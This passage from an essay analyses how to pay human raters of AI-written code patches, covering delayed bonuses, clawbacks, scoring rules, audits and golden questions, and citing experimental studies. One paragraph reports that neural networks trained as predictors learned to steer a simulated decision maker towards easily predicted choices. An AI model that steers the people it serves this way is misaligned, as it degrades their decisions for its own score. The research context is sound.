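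Officers also scored each applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100, but the scores had no effect on pay, and the researchers promised not to review them. According to the paper's introduction, officers on volume pay inflated the scores by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, but the largest estimate in its results is 0.16. In the comparison of the same officers and files, the inflation almost disappears (0.006 for the overall score). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that volume pay distorts people's judgment of risk and not just their decisions.

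Differences between officers were larger than any effect of pay. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort read about 45% more sections than one at the 25th. When information was free, strong incentives added only about 0.4 sections to an average of five, or 8%. A payer might therefore gain more by finding diligent raters than by designing a better bonus.

### The 90-day delay

The researchers studied delayed pay in the sessions where officers had to buy information. Strong incentives raised effort by 1.225 when paid immediately. When the same incentives were paid 90 days later, effort was 0.454 lower than under weak incentives paid immediately.

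These numbers are almost certainly rupees, though the paper describes them in one place as sections of the file and in another as the amount spent on information. At 3 rupees a section, 1.225 rupees buys about 0.4 of a section, close to the increase of 0.345 in the paper's separate count of sections read. By that count, officers read 0.269 fewer sections under the late strong contract than under prompt weak pay, or 0.008 more in the comparison of the same officers and files.

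The introduction gives a much smaller figure, a 5% to 14% decline in effort, because it measures the decline against all the reading officers did. Officers who had to pay for information still read about four sections per file, and losing 0.24 to 0.61 of a section is roughly 6% to 15% of that. The delay eliminated most of the extra effort that strong incentives had produced, but officers did most of their reading regardless of the contract.

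Even "wiped out" may be too strong. The comparison above sets late strong pay against prompt weak pay, and delay reduced effort under the weak contract too. To see what strong incentives still achieved after a delay, it is fairer to compare them with weak incentives that were equally late:

| Rupees spent per file, relative to prompt weak pay | Prompt | 90 days late | Prompt (same officers and files) | 90 days late (same officers and files) |
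|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak contract | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Strong contract | 1.23 | −0.45 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Strong minus weak | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

By this comparison, the late strong contract kept 7% of its effect on spending in one analysis and 36% in the other. For sections read, it kept none of its effect in one and 62% in the other. If the effect of a bonus is proportional to *D*, the officers' *D* for 90 days was between 0 and about 0.6. The range is wide partly because the late strong contract covers only 450 decisions, or about 75 sessions. A payer who assumed a *D* of 0.8, which is above the whole range, would probably have set the bonus too low.

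The delay's effect on loan profits is less clear. Compared with prompt weak pay in these sessions, profit per approved loan was $40 higher under prompt strong incentives and $60 lower under late strong incentives. However, the difference between prompt and late strong incentives could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). The paper's conclusion that the delay dramatically reduced profitability as well as effort therefore goes further than its results, at least for the strong contract.

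Delay seems to have weakened bad incentives too. Volume pay reduced profit per approved loan by $166 when it was paid promptly and by only $55 when it was paid late, although this difference is also uncertain (*p* = 0.10). Paying raters late might therefore slightly reduce the damage from volume pay, but a developer would do better not to pay for volume at all.

The officers didn't learn which contract they had until a session had begun, so the experiment can't show whether late pay would drive people away. It also can't separate impatience from inflation, because the number of rupees paid didn't depend on when the payment arrived.

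### Pressing keys for a later cent

A much larger experiment found that delay made little difference. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point. The researchers divided the workers at random into 18 groups of about 550, most of which could earn something extra. These are the groups that bear on late or uncertain pay:

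| Extra pay per 100 points | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent within a day | 2,029 |
| 1 cent after two weeks | 2,004 |
| 1 cent after four weeks | 1,970 |
| 10 cents within a day | 2,175 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents | 1,977 |
| 1% chance of $1 | 1,896 |

A four-week wait lowered the average score by 59 points, or 3%. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a difference of less than about 85 points between groups could be due to chance. The 208 academics who forecast the results expected a bigger drop, to an average of 1,895.

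Once these workers earned anything per point, the amount made little difference, so their results don't show that delay hardly matters for raters. A cent per 100 points raised the score by 33% over no extra pay, but paying ten times as much added only another 7%. Most workers were already pressing keys almost as fast as they could. DellaVigna and Pope estimate an elasticity of 0.03, which means 1% more pay produces about 0.03% more presses.

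The same elasticity implies that a small drop in effort reflects a large drop in perceived pay. For the score to fall by 3%, participants must have valued the later cent at well under half a cent. The researchers' estimates support this. Their model applies a discount factor of 0.75 for each week of waiting and multiplies any delayed payment by a further 1.17. (A multiplier below 1 would have indicated present bias, an extra reluctance to wait at all.) Together, these give a *D* of about 0.37 for four weeks, a steeper discount than any in the table of bonuses above.

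That estimate is nearly useless as a guide to real raters, because the calculation also magnifies chance variation. If the four-week group's average had been two standard errors higher or lower, with everything else unchanged, *D* would have been about 0.95 or 0.15. The published range for the weekly factor is 0.33 to 1.5, and a factor above 1 would mean that people preferred to wait.

Judging a patch is also a different kind of effort from pressing keys. A keyboard worker who loses interest presses a little more slowly, but a rater who no longer finds it worthwhile to trace a patch through the program may skip the check altogether, as in the example where the benefit fell from 80 cents to 50. The keyboard workers could also watch their points add up with every press, while a rater can spend 15 minutes looking for a defect that isn't there.

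The result for the 1% chance of $1 is more informative, because the gap of 133 points is too large to be random variation. Workers in this group stood to earn the same on average as those paid a sure cent, yet they scored about the same as a group paid only a tenth of a cent per 100 points, which scored 1,883. So a small chance of a large payment motivated workers roughly as much as a sure payment of a tenth of its average value. The academics had expected it to motivate them considerably more.

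This should worry a payer who plans to pay larger sums on fewer checked cases, though the effect may be weaker elsewhere. DellaVigna and Pope found four earlier papers comparing unlikely payments with sure ones, on tasks such as completing surveys, and the average drop in effort in those papers was less than half as large. In their own experiment, a 50% chance of 2 cents reduced effort little or not at all, so moderate odds may be safe.

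### Taking money back

Under the strong loan contract, officers lost 100 rupees for a default, but nobody could leave a session owing money, a limit economists call limited liability. An officer who had approved two bad loans and no good ones had a total of −200 rupees and would have received no incentive pay. Avoiding one of those mistakes would have raised the total to −100, but the officer would still have received nothing. Raters are in the same position if the payer can withhold a bonus but can't take anything else from them. A rater who has probably already lost this month's bonus has little financial reason to check the remaining patches.

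With a clawback, the payer hands over the money at the start and takes it back if the output fails. Raters don't have to wait, which will appeal to those who need the money now, but impatient raters discount the loss because it comes late.

In the patch example, suppose the payer immediately pays $10 for each approval and $5 for each rejection, and reclaims the $10 if a defect appears within 90 days. To a rater with a *D* of 0.8, losing $10 in 90 days is like losing $8 now, so approving a patch that is certain to fail is still worth $2. Rejecting it is worth $5, so the rater gains $3 by catching the defect, compared with $4 if all payments arrive on day 90. For a rater with a *D* of 0.5, approving and rejecting the patch are both worth $5, so catching the defect gains nothing.

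The clawback also moves the dividing line. The rater with a *D* of 0.8 will now approve patches with up to a 62.5% chance of a defect, although the developer's limit for patch A is 50%. The implied discount weight *d* is 0.8, equal to *D*. Under this contract, raters discount the developer's later costs as much as they discount their own later pay.

The payer could correct for this by reclaiming more than it paid the rater for that patch, in this case $12.50. But most raters work through intermediaries, some only briefly, and a rater who has left the platform is hard to charge. Deducting the money from later pay works only on raters who stay, and it gives those with the most failures pending a reason to leave.

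Cole and colleagues tested a version without the delay. In 163 sessions under the strong contract, officers received 200 rupees at the start and could lose it through bad decisions. The sum covered the worst possible result, so every mistake cost them money. These officers spent 1.90 rupees more per file on information than officers on weak pay. Under the strong contract without the 200 rupees, officers spent 1.23 more, and the difference might be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). Officers who received the 200 rupees also approved slightly fewer loans, but profit per approved loan was almost the same, and the loans they approved had looked riskier to other officers. These results do little to justify the trouble of a clawback, though Cole and colleagues point out that real loan officers can also lose their jobs, so greater liability might matter more at work than in the laboratory.

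A clawback might still motivate raters more than an ordinary bonus, since people often dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount, but an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope found no clear evidence of this. They promised one group 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points, and told another that the 40 cents was already theirs but that they would lose it if they fell short. The first group averaged 2,136 points and the second 2,155, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doubling the ordinary bonus to 80 cents produced an average of 2,188.

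## Paying raters for accurate predictions

Under the $10 bonus contract, a rater only approves or rejects each patch. The payer could instead ask for a prediction, such as the probability that the patch will cause a defect within 90 days, and pay more the closer the prediction is to the outcome. The case for this is mostly mathematical. The experimental evidence comes from a forecasting platform and laboratory games, not from people rating AI outputs.

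### The quadratic rule

Let *r* be the rater's reported probability of a defect, and let *y* be 1 if a defect appears and 0 otherwise. For each dollar at stake, the quadratic rule pays 1 − (*r* − *y*)². A rater who reports 30% gets 91 cents if the patch holds up and 51 cents if it fails. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a version of this rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

If the rater believes that the probability is *q*, their average payment is

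$$q\,[1-(r-1)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2$$

The report *r* appears only in the last term, which lowers the average payment unless *r* equals *q*. A rater who wants the most money on average should therefore report exactly what they believe.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) defines a scoring rule as any formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. A rule is proper if an honest forecast earns at least as much on average as any other, and strictly proper if it earns more than any other. A fixed payment of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast earns the same. Flat pay therefore gives raters no reason to lie about a patch or to examine it.

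The quadratic rule is strictly proper, but its penalties for moderate errors are small. If the true risk is 30%, a rater who reports 30% earns an average of 79 cents per dollar at stake, and one who reports 10% earns only 4 cents less.

The reward for investigating can be smaller still. Suppose half the patches carry a 30% risk, like patch A, and half carry a 5% risk, like patch B, and the rater can tell them apart only by tracing the code. A rater who skips the check and reports 17.5% every time loses an average of only 1.6 cents per dollar at stake. To motivate a rater who would pay 70 cents to avoid tracing the code, the payer has to put about $45 at stake on every patch and will pay out about $39 on average. When defects are rare, even perfect foresight adds little to a rater's pay. At the 4.5% rate of verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a rater who reported 4.5%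 for every patch without reading any would earn an average of 95.7 cents per dollar at stake, and one who knew every outcome in advance would earn the full dollar.

However, the $10-or-$5 contract does worse in the example with patches A and B. Both risks are below 50%, so the rater approves both patches with or without the check and earns nothing extra by doing it.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every payment reduces the bill without changing which report is best. But a rater who reported 5% for a patch that failed might then owe money, and raters, like the loan officers, usually can't be made to pay.

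The payer can also change the shape of the rule. Under the quadratic rule, an honest rater's average pay forms a U when plotted against the believed risk, falling from $1 at 0% to 75 cents at 50% and rising to $1 again at 100%. For each possible report, a straight line touching the curve at that point shows the average pay for making that report at every believed risk. The line is below the curve everywhere else, so misreporting lowers a rater's average pay. Any curve that bends upwards throughout gives a strictly proper rule, and a sharper bend means a larger penalty for misreporting nearby. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) suggests bending the curve most sharply at the probabilities where the decision changes, which would be 50% for patch A and 35% for patch B.

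### Why the wait cancels out

Suppose the payer puts *k* dollars at stake and settles everything on day 90. To a rater with a payment discount of *D*, a report of *r* is worth

$$D \times k \times [1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2]$$

today. *D* multiplies the value of every report by the same amount, so the best report is still *q*. This follows from a general property of scoring rules, which *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) also uses: multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper. With $60 at stake and a true risk of 30%, the values today are:

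| *D* | Reporting 30% | Reporting 10% | Best report | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47.40 | $45.00 | 30% | $0.94 |
| 0.8 | $37.92 | $36.00 | 30% | $0.75 |
| 0.5 | $23.70 | $22.50 | 30% | $0.47 |

The last column shows the gain from finding out whether a patch carries a 30% or a 5% risk. *D* reduces this gain. A rater with a *D* of 0.5 has no reason to lie, but also no reason to do a check that they would want 70 cents to do. That rater will honestly report 17.5% for every patch, which doesn't help distinguish the riskier patches from the safer ones.

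The implied discount weight *d* also doesn't affect which report earns the most. A rater who doesn't care at all what happens to the developer in three months still earns the most by reporting 30%. The payer can therefore get an honest prediction even from a rater who is impatient and unconcerned about the user, and having that prediction makes it easier to estimate *d* from the same rater's choices.

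In a laboratory experiment on public goods, where people decide how much to contribute to a common benefit, Kölle (2018) found that contributions did not change when the costs and benefits were delayed together, as one would expect if a shared delay cancels out. The parallel with prediction is loose, because the participants were deciding how much to cooperate.

It is less clear how much a delay reduces effort. Paying the loan officers 90 days late eliminated most of the extra effort that strong incentives had produced. But *Time Discounting In Strategic Contests* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) found no evidence that people competing in the laboratory significantly discounted later prizes. Those participants were deciding how much money to invest, and their choices may not predict how closely a rater will read code.

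### Pay dates that depend on the outcome

The cancellation requires the payer to settle on the same date whatever the outcome, and a payer could easily break this rule by accident. If a patch crashes the program on day 10, the outcome is already known and the payer may see no reason to wait. If nothing goes wrong, the payer has to wait until day 90 to be sure.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this arrangement rewards impatient forecasters for exaggerating. Money that arrives soon after a defect counts almost in full, while money that arrives on day 90 counts for less, so it pays to do well in the cases where the patch fails. Let *D*₁ be today's value of a dollar paid after a defect and *D*₀ the value of a dollar paid on day 90. Under the quadratic rule, their result amounts to a best report of

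$$r = \frac{q D_1}{q D_1 + (1-q) D_0}$$

If the payer settles defects almost immediately (*D*₁ = 1), a rater with a *D*₀ of 0.8 should report a 30% risk as 35%, and one with a *D*₀ of 0.5 should report it as 46%. The more impatient rater would also report a 40% risk as 57%. The developer's limit for patch A is 50%, so the developer would reject it even though it was worth using. An observer would think this rater was unusually worried about later problems.

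Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events for reputation points. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. For 775 of them, such as those about who would win an election, the date of the answer was fixed in advance. Another 798 asked whether something would happen before a deadline, so a "yes" could come early but a "no" had to wait for the deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the events that could come early happened 17.1%. The gap remained when they compared the same person's forecasts on both types of question and balanced the topics.

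The theory predicts this pattern, but impatience may not be the cause. People who overestimate how much will change before a deadline would produce the same gap, no matter what or when they were paid. Forecasters also received only points for most forecasts, and people may not discount points as they discount wages.

The simple remedy for patches is for the payer to hold all the money until day 90, even when the defect appears on day 3. Hoga and Lehmann are less hopeful about events with no natural deadline, such as volcanic eruptions, because few forecasters will wait decades for a payment. A payer who can't wait might instead use surrogate scoring rules, which score predictions against an early signal and correct for its errors.

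Paying in stages causes a different problem if the rater gives only one number. Suppose the payer scores that number twice for equal stakes, first against a reviewer's verdict today and then against the outcome on day 90. The rater thinks the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a defect and that the 90-day risk is 30%. The rater's best answer is then (0.10 + 0.30*D*) / (1 + *D*). This is 20% for a perfectly patient rater and 16.7% for one who values money on day 90 half as much as money today (*D* = 0.5). Neither figure matches the rater's estimate of either probability. The payer should ask two questions and score each answer on its own date, so that *D* doesn't affect the best answer to either.

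### Approval fees and risk aversion

Some raters will gain from the decision itself. For example, a platform might pay the rater $2 immediately for every patch the developer merges, in addition to the $60 at stake on the prediction. Assume for now that the developer runs every patch on a test system for 90 days, and so learns the outcome whether or not it merges the patch.

If a developer merges only patches with a reported risk below 50%, a rater who honestly reports a 60% risk gets no fee, because the patch isn't merged. Reporting just under 50% instead earns the rater $2 now but lowers the expected prediction payment on day 90 by 60 cents, which is worth 48 cents today at a *D* of 0.8. At that *D*, the rater gains by underreporting risks of up to 70% to get patches merged. The limit is 68% for a perfectly patient rater and 76% at a *D* of 0.5. *D* matters again because the fee and the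 prediction payment fall on different dates.

Boutilier studied this problem using the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony outdoors. The forecaster is related to the owner of the indoor venue and would like to predict rain. A compensation rule solves this with a payment that offsets what the expert gains or loses from the decision, so that only accuracy affects the total. For the patches, the payer could also give the rater $2 for a rejection, on the same day it would have paid for a merge.

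To calculate the compensation, the payer has to know what the rater stands to gain. It knows its own fee, but may not know that the rater hopes for a job with the company whose model wrote the patch. Boutilier shows that if the payer can bound the size of an expert's hidden interest, it can also bound how far the expert will misreport and how much harm the resulting decisions will do.

The proof of honesty also assumes that the rater cares only about average pay. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for questioning experts, explains that scoring rules treat the expert as indifferent to how risky the payment is. Many people would accept a slightly lower average for a steadier income, and under the quadratic rule they can get one by moving their report towards 50%, where the payment is 75 cents whatever happens. If a rater's satisfaction rises with the square root of each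 payment, the rater does best by reporting about 35% when the true risk is 30%, and about 10.5% when it is 5%. Settling everything on one date doesn't fix this, because *D* still cancels but the rater's dislike of risk still affects which report they prefer.

This distortion should be smaller for raters who judge hundreds of patches for small stakes. The payer could also turn the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. Because there are then only two possible payments, even a cautious rater does best by maximising the chance of the larger one. DellaVigna and Pope's keyboard experiment suggests that this could motivate raters almost as well as guaranteed pay, as long as the odds of winning are moderate.

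Prizes for the most accurate raters are riskier. Hoga and Lehmann cite research suggesting that competing forecasters may make their predictions more extreme to stand out, or keep them close to everyone else's to avoid finishing last.

### Who decides how much later costs count

The developer decides how bad a defect would be and how much a defect in three months should count today, because a prediction of 30% gives only the probability of a defect. If the developer gives later defects full weight, it uses patch B. A team building a demonstration that it will delete next week can take the same two predictions, give later defects no weight, and use patch A.

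One set of predictions can serve both teams only if it is well calibrated, meaning that patches given a 30% risk fail about 30% of the time. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that decision makers can then take the predictions at face value, whatever their payoffs. It also shows that the harm from poor calibration depends on who uses the predictions. In one of its examples, events predicted at 40% happen 20% of the time and events predicted at 60% happen 80% of the time. A user whose threshold is 50% loses nothing, because the actual rates fall on the same sides of 50% as the predictions. But a developer whose limit is 35%, as for patch B, would reject patches with a predicted risk of 40% when their actual risk is 20%.

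Choices are harder to reuse. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, point out that the meaning of a choice depends on the payment rule. Under the $10-or-$5 contract, an approval means the rater thinks the risk is below 50%. A hospital that would accept a risk of at most 10% can't tell from the approval whether the patch is safe enough.

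A rater's choice is even less informative when the rater has no clear rule for making it. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI assistance. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Raters told to pick the better patch also lack that information if nobody tells them how to weigh tidy code now against a crash months later.

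The payer can fill this gap by basing pay on a combined value, defined as a patch's immediate value minus δ times its later cost. Suppose the rater picks a patch and receives a small share of its combined value on day 90. A rater who wants the money then picks patch A if δ is below 0.6, the same threshold as for *d*. But the contract sets δ, which replaces whatever weight the rater would have given to later costs.

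This δ is a discount factor, so the payer has to choose a discount rate. A company that discounts at 10% a year should set δ at about 0.98 for a 90-day wait. A δ of 0.6 would mean discounting at almost 700% a year, which is hard to defend. But a payer can set a low δ without noticing. Paying a bonus whenever maintainers merge a patch sets δ to zero, and a 90-day window gives no weight to anything that breaks after day 90.

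Splitting the payment also changes the weight. If the payer pays the share of today's value immediately and deducts the later cost on day 90, the weight becomes δ × *D*. A rater with a *D* of 0.5 would then pick patch A even if δ is 1.

The payment formula can still depend on δ even when raters are asked for a probability. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The rater states a probability, the payer works out the best choice at that probability, and the rater earns what that choice turns out to be worth. This rewards honest reporting, but the formula includes the payer's weighting. The quadratic rule avoids this because it uses only the stated probability and whether a defect appeared.

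### The patch that nobody merges

All of this assumed that the developer learns what happens to every patch. In practice, the developer merges one of two patches and never finds out how the other would have done. If the developer therefore scores only the prediction for the merged patch, the rater has a reason to influence which patch gets merged.

Suppose the developer has to merge a patch today and will take whichever one the rater says is less risky. Patch A has a 30% risk and patch C a 95% risk. If the rater reports both honestly, the developer merges A and the rater earns an average of 79 cents per dollar at stake. If the rater reports 99% for A and 95% for C, the developer merges C, which will almost certainly fail, and the rater earns an average of 95 cents per dollar. With $60 at stake, lying earns the rater an extra $9.75 on average, and nobody can catch the lie because patch A was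 never used.

The rater prefers patch C because its outcome is easier to predict. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme example in which the best option leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and another option always ends badly. Under the quadratic rule, the expert recommends the bad option because its outcome is certain.

That exact case should be uncommon for code. The U-shaped curve is symmetrical, so a 30% risk is as hard to predict as a 70% risk, and the rater gains by promoting a bad patch over patch A only if the bad patch's risk is above 70%. A quick test would expose many patches that bad. If two patches both have risks below 50%, the safer one is also more predictable.

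The scheme is more likely to make the developer reject a valuable patch with an uncertain outcome. Suppose patch A were worth 20 instead of 10. Its net value would be 14, against 6 for patch B, so the developer should merge it. But B's outcome, with a 5% risk, is as easy to predict as C's, with a 95% risk. By claiming that A has a 99% risk, which cuts its apparent net value to 0.2, the rater gets B merged and again gains $9.75. A developer who trained a model on the resulting choices would teach it to prefer predictable patches over more valuable ones.

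Steering can also happen when the payer rewards a second rater for improving on the first rater's prediction. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current prediction is that solar has a two-thirds chance of profit and wind has two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind prediction hasn't improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar prediction.

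In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the payer always takes the option that looks best, no payment rule can make a rater strictly prefer honesty about all the options, because the predictions for unused options are never tested. They also proved that a rule that treats good and bad outcomes alike can't even guarantee that the payer ends up with its preferred option. Overcoming these limits therefore requires changing how the payer chooses, adding more raters, or building the payer's preferences into the payment rule.

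### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can reward honest predictions about every option, provided each option has some chance of being used. The payer divides the score for the option it uses by the probability of having used it. Suppose the basic stake is $60, and the developer has a 95% chance of merging the patch that looks better and a 5% chance of merging the other. The stake becomes about $63 on the better-looking patch and $1,200 on the other. Averaged over the random choice, each prediction has $60 at stake, so the rater can't gain by changing which patch is more likely to be merged.

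They compare the payer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the same division by the selection probability from a much more general theorem about truthful reporting, so a payer is unlikely to find a formula that avoids it.

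The developer loses fairly little when the options are close. Using patch A (net value 4) instead of patch B (net value 6) one time in 20 loses 0.1 per pair on average. But the developer would also have to merge patch C one time in 20 when it comes up, and raters may reasonably doubt that any manager would. If they don't believe it, the incentive disappears. A lower probability reduces the average loss but requires a larger stake, which rises to $6,000 for a 1% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that would shift the payer's risk to a third party. Raters would still face their side of the gamble, and the keyboard experiment suggests that people give little weight to a 1% chance of a large payment.

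Running the unused patch on a test system would be safer than merging it, and would give every prediction an outcome. But it would miss defects that appear only when real customers use the program.

### Competing raters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes a rater's incentive to steer the developer towards a patch whose results are easy to predict. Two or more raters compete, and each is paid their own score minus the average score of the others. If one rater steers the developer towards a predictable patch, everyone's score rises by the same amount, so that rater gains nothing.

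In the simplest version, the developer believes the most favourable prediction it receives for each patch. If one rater tries the earlier trick and reports 99% for patch A while a colleague reports 30%, the developer believes the colleague and merges A. With $60 at stake, the first rater then loses an average of $28.57 to the colleague. Making patch C look safe doesn't work either, because the colleague can report 95% and profit when C fails. Hudson proves that whenever no rater can do better by changing their own report, the developer gets its preferred patch and an honest prediction for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this.

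The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, but raters don't. Suppose a rater has traced patch A through the program and the colleague has not. The rater expects to win if the developer merges A, and to break even if the developer merges a patch that neither has studied. The rater would therefore like A to be merged, and might skew the prediction to make that more likely. Raters also have little incentive to predict accurately for patches that nobody uses, although a competitor could exploit a wildly wrong report.

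Honest raters who know the same things on average earn nothing from the competition, so the payer has to cover their effort with a wage. Raters who lose have to give money back, unless the payer adds enough to every payment to prevent that. Hudson designed the incentives for AI systems that make predictions and tested them on small neural networks. The networks predicted outcomes for a simulated decision maker, which used the predictions to choose among eight actions. Networks trained without competition learned to steer the choice, while those trained with it became more accurate and served the decision maker better. No people took part, so the experiment didn't test what happens when raters on the same platform can talk to each other.

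### Paying for a recommendation

The payer could also stop asking about the unused patch. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert which option to take and paying them a percentage of the profit. The expert and the payer then both want the more profitable option, so the payer can follow the advice every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payment formulas make an expert recommend the best option. The payment has to be a fixed amount plus a non-negative share of the payer's gain. The payer can sell these shares at rising prices, and the expert will buy until the next one costs more than they think it is worth. The payer learns from this how good the expert expects the outcome to be, but the expert has no strict incentive to report anything else truthfully. An extra reward for predicting the defect itself would again give the expert a reason to favor patches that are easy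 to predict.

A rater paid this way would recommend patch B and reveal that it is worth about 6, but might not reveal the 5% risk. That 6 already includes the developer's δ, so a user who weighs later outcomes differently can't tell which patch to prefer. The developer also has to put a value on everything it cares about before it can pay a share. This is feasible for an online shop that loses sales whenever its program crashes, but much harder for advice about whether to leave a job.

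## Checking a sample and paying before outcomes are known

A payer who doesn't want to wait 90 days for defects to appear can ask an expert to examine some of the patches now, and pay raters for agreeing with the expert. Such an audit also works for patches that nobody merges, since the expert can still read them. But the payer relies on the expert to foresee later problems. Much of the research on audits and their substitutes is mathematical. Most of the field evidence comes from social media moderation and forecasts of scientific replications, although one experiment paid people to judge AI responses.

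### Audit pay

Suppose a payer wants a correct rating to earn *b* dollars on average but can afford to audit only a share *q* of all ratings. After the rater submits the ratings, the payer picks some at random to audit and pays *b*/*q* for each one that matches the auditor's rating. A correct rating then earns *q* × *b*/*q* = *b* on average, whatever *q* is. If *b* is $5 and *q* is 5%, the rater gets $100 for each matching audited rating and nothing extra for the others.

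If 80% of patches are sound, as in the earlier bonus example, and the auditor is always right, a rater who approves every patch unread agrees with the auditor 80% of the time. Suppose a rater who traces each patch through the program agrees 95% of the time. The payer audits an average of five out of 100 ratings, so the careful rater earns $475 on average and the careless one $400. Tracing a patch therefore earns the rater an extra 75 cents on average, just above the 70 cents that this rater would pay to avoid it. If an audit takes an hour of a $60-an-hour engineer's time, auditing costs an average of $3 per rating, compared with $60 if every rating were audited. Raters are also paid within days, so their payment discount *D* hardly matters.

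More generally, let *B* be the payment for an audited rating that agrees, *c* the cost of effort to the rater, and *h* and *l* the chances of agreeing with and without that effort. Effort is worthwhile when *qBh* − *c* is at least *qBl*, so the smallest sufficient audit rate is

$$q_{\min} = \frac{c}{B\,(h-l)}$$

If the payer always sets *B* to *b*/*q*, then *q* cancels and the condition becomes *b*(*h* − *l*) ≥ *c*. In the example, any audit rate works as long as *b* is at least $4.67. On paper, the payer could audit one rating in 10,000 and pay about $50,000 for it. Real raters would probably not respond to that as the formula predicts, given how little a 1% chance of $1 motivated the keyboard workers. The payer will therefore have some ceiling on *B*, and the ceiling determines how much auditing it needs:

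| Most the payer will pay for one audited rating | Smallest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 4.7% |
| $50 | 9.3% |
| $20 | 23% |
| $10 | 47% |
| $4 | None is enough |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive the same condition for students who grade each other's work while teaching assistants check a sample. Unchecked work earns a fixed reward, which doesn't change the formula because students get it whether or not they made an effort. A payer can likewise combine audit pay with an ordinary hourly wage.

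The payer needs fewer audits if the audit rate depends on the rating. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) prove this for work with two possible grades in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*. In the patch example, suppose a careful rater misjudges 5% of sound patches and 5% of bad ones, and the payer still offers $100. Auditing 1% of approvals and 4% of rejections would then be enough, which is about 1.7% of a careful rater's work instead of 4.7%. A rater who approves everything unread earns an average of 80 cents per patch, as does one who rejects everything. A rater who traces the code earns an average of $1.52, or 72 cents more.

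The scheme audits rejections more often than approvals, even though approvals let defects through, because an audit is a chance to earn $100. Auditing more approvals would make it more attractive to approve patches unread. Zarkoob and colleagues find that, for the same reason, the payer must sometimes ignore a verdict it already has. If an expert examines a patch because one rater rejected it, the payer shouldn't automatically use the expert's verdict to pay another rater who approved it.

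### What the auditor has to know

None of this gives raters a reason to look further ahead than the auditor does. Suppose a rater must choose between patch A, which is tidier but has a 30% risk of a defect, and patch B, which is worth more once later costs are counted in full. The auditor has a probability *k* of noticing patch A's risk and preferring B, and otherwise prefers A. Because raters are paid for agreeing with the auditor, a rater who has found the risk has a probability *k* of being paid for choosing B and 1 − *k* of being paid for choosing A. If *k* is below 50%, the rater earns more on average by ignoring the risk and choosing A.

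An auditor may also notice the risk but not care about it. Choosing B requires a discount weight *d* of at least 0.6, so an auditor with a lower *d* will mark the careful rater wrong every time. The payer therefore has to tell auditors how much later outcomes should count, and give them resources that raters lack, such as more time, a test system or records of how similar code has failed.

Giving the auditor the actual outcomes doesn't help if raters are still paid for picking the winner. Suppose the payer has run both patches on a test system for 90 days. Patch A was worth 10 if it held up and −10 if it failed, and patch B was worth 7 or −13. If A had a 30% chance of failing and B had an independent 5% chance, B turns out better only when A fails and B doesn't, which happens 28.5% of the time. A rater paid for picking the winner would choose A, even though B is worth more on average (6 against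 4). The payer can avoid this by paying a share of each patch's realised value, or by asking for a probability and scoring it with the quadratic rule.

### Golden questions

The payer can audit raters without needing an expert each time by using golden questions, whose answers the payer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a rater a base wage plus a bonus for doing well enough on *n* such questions.

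Lengthening the test reduces mistakes in awarding the bonus only slowly, because raters adjust their effort to it. A longer test lets them judge more precisely how much effort they need to pass, so they can ease off until they are just above the pass mark. To keep them at the intended effort, the company has to move the pass mark closer to that level. The chance that a rater working at that level fails then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). By that formula, going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. If effort were fixed, the chance of wrongly failing a good rater would fall exponentially with *n*.

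The model implies that the questions need nearly certain answers, because on a question that divides careful people, a thoughtful answer looks the same as a random one. The questions also need to look like the rest of the work, or raters will make an effort only on the ones that count. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the pairs of responses it is most confident about, then having experts filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of cases where it was most confident.

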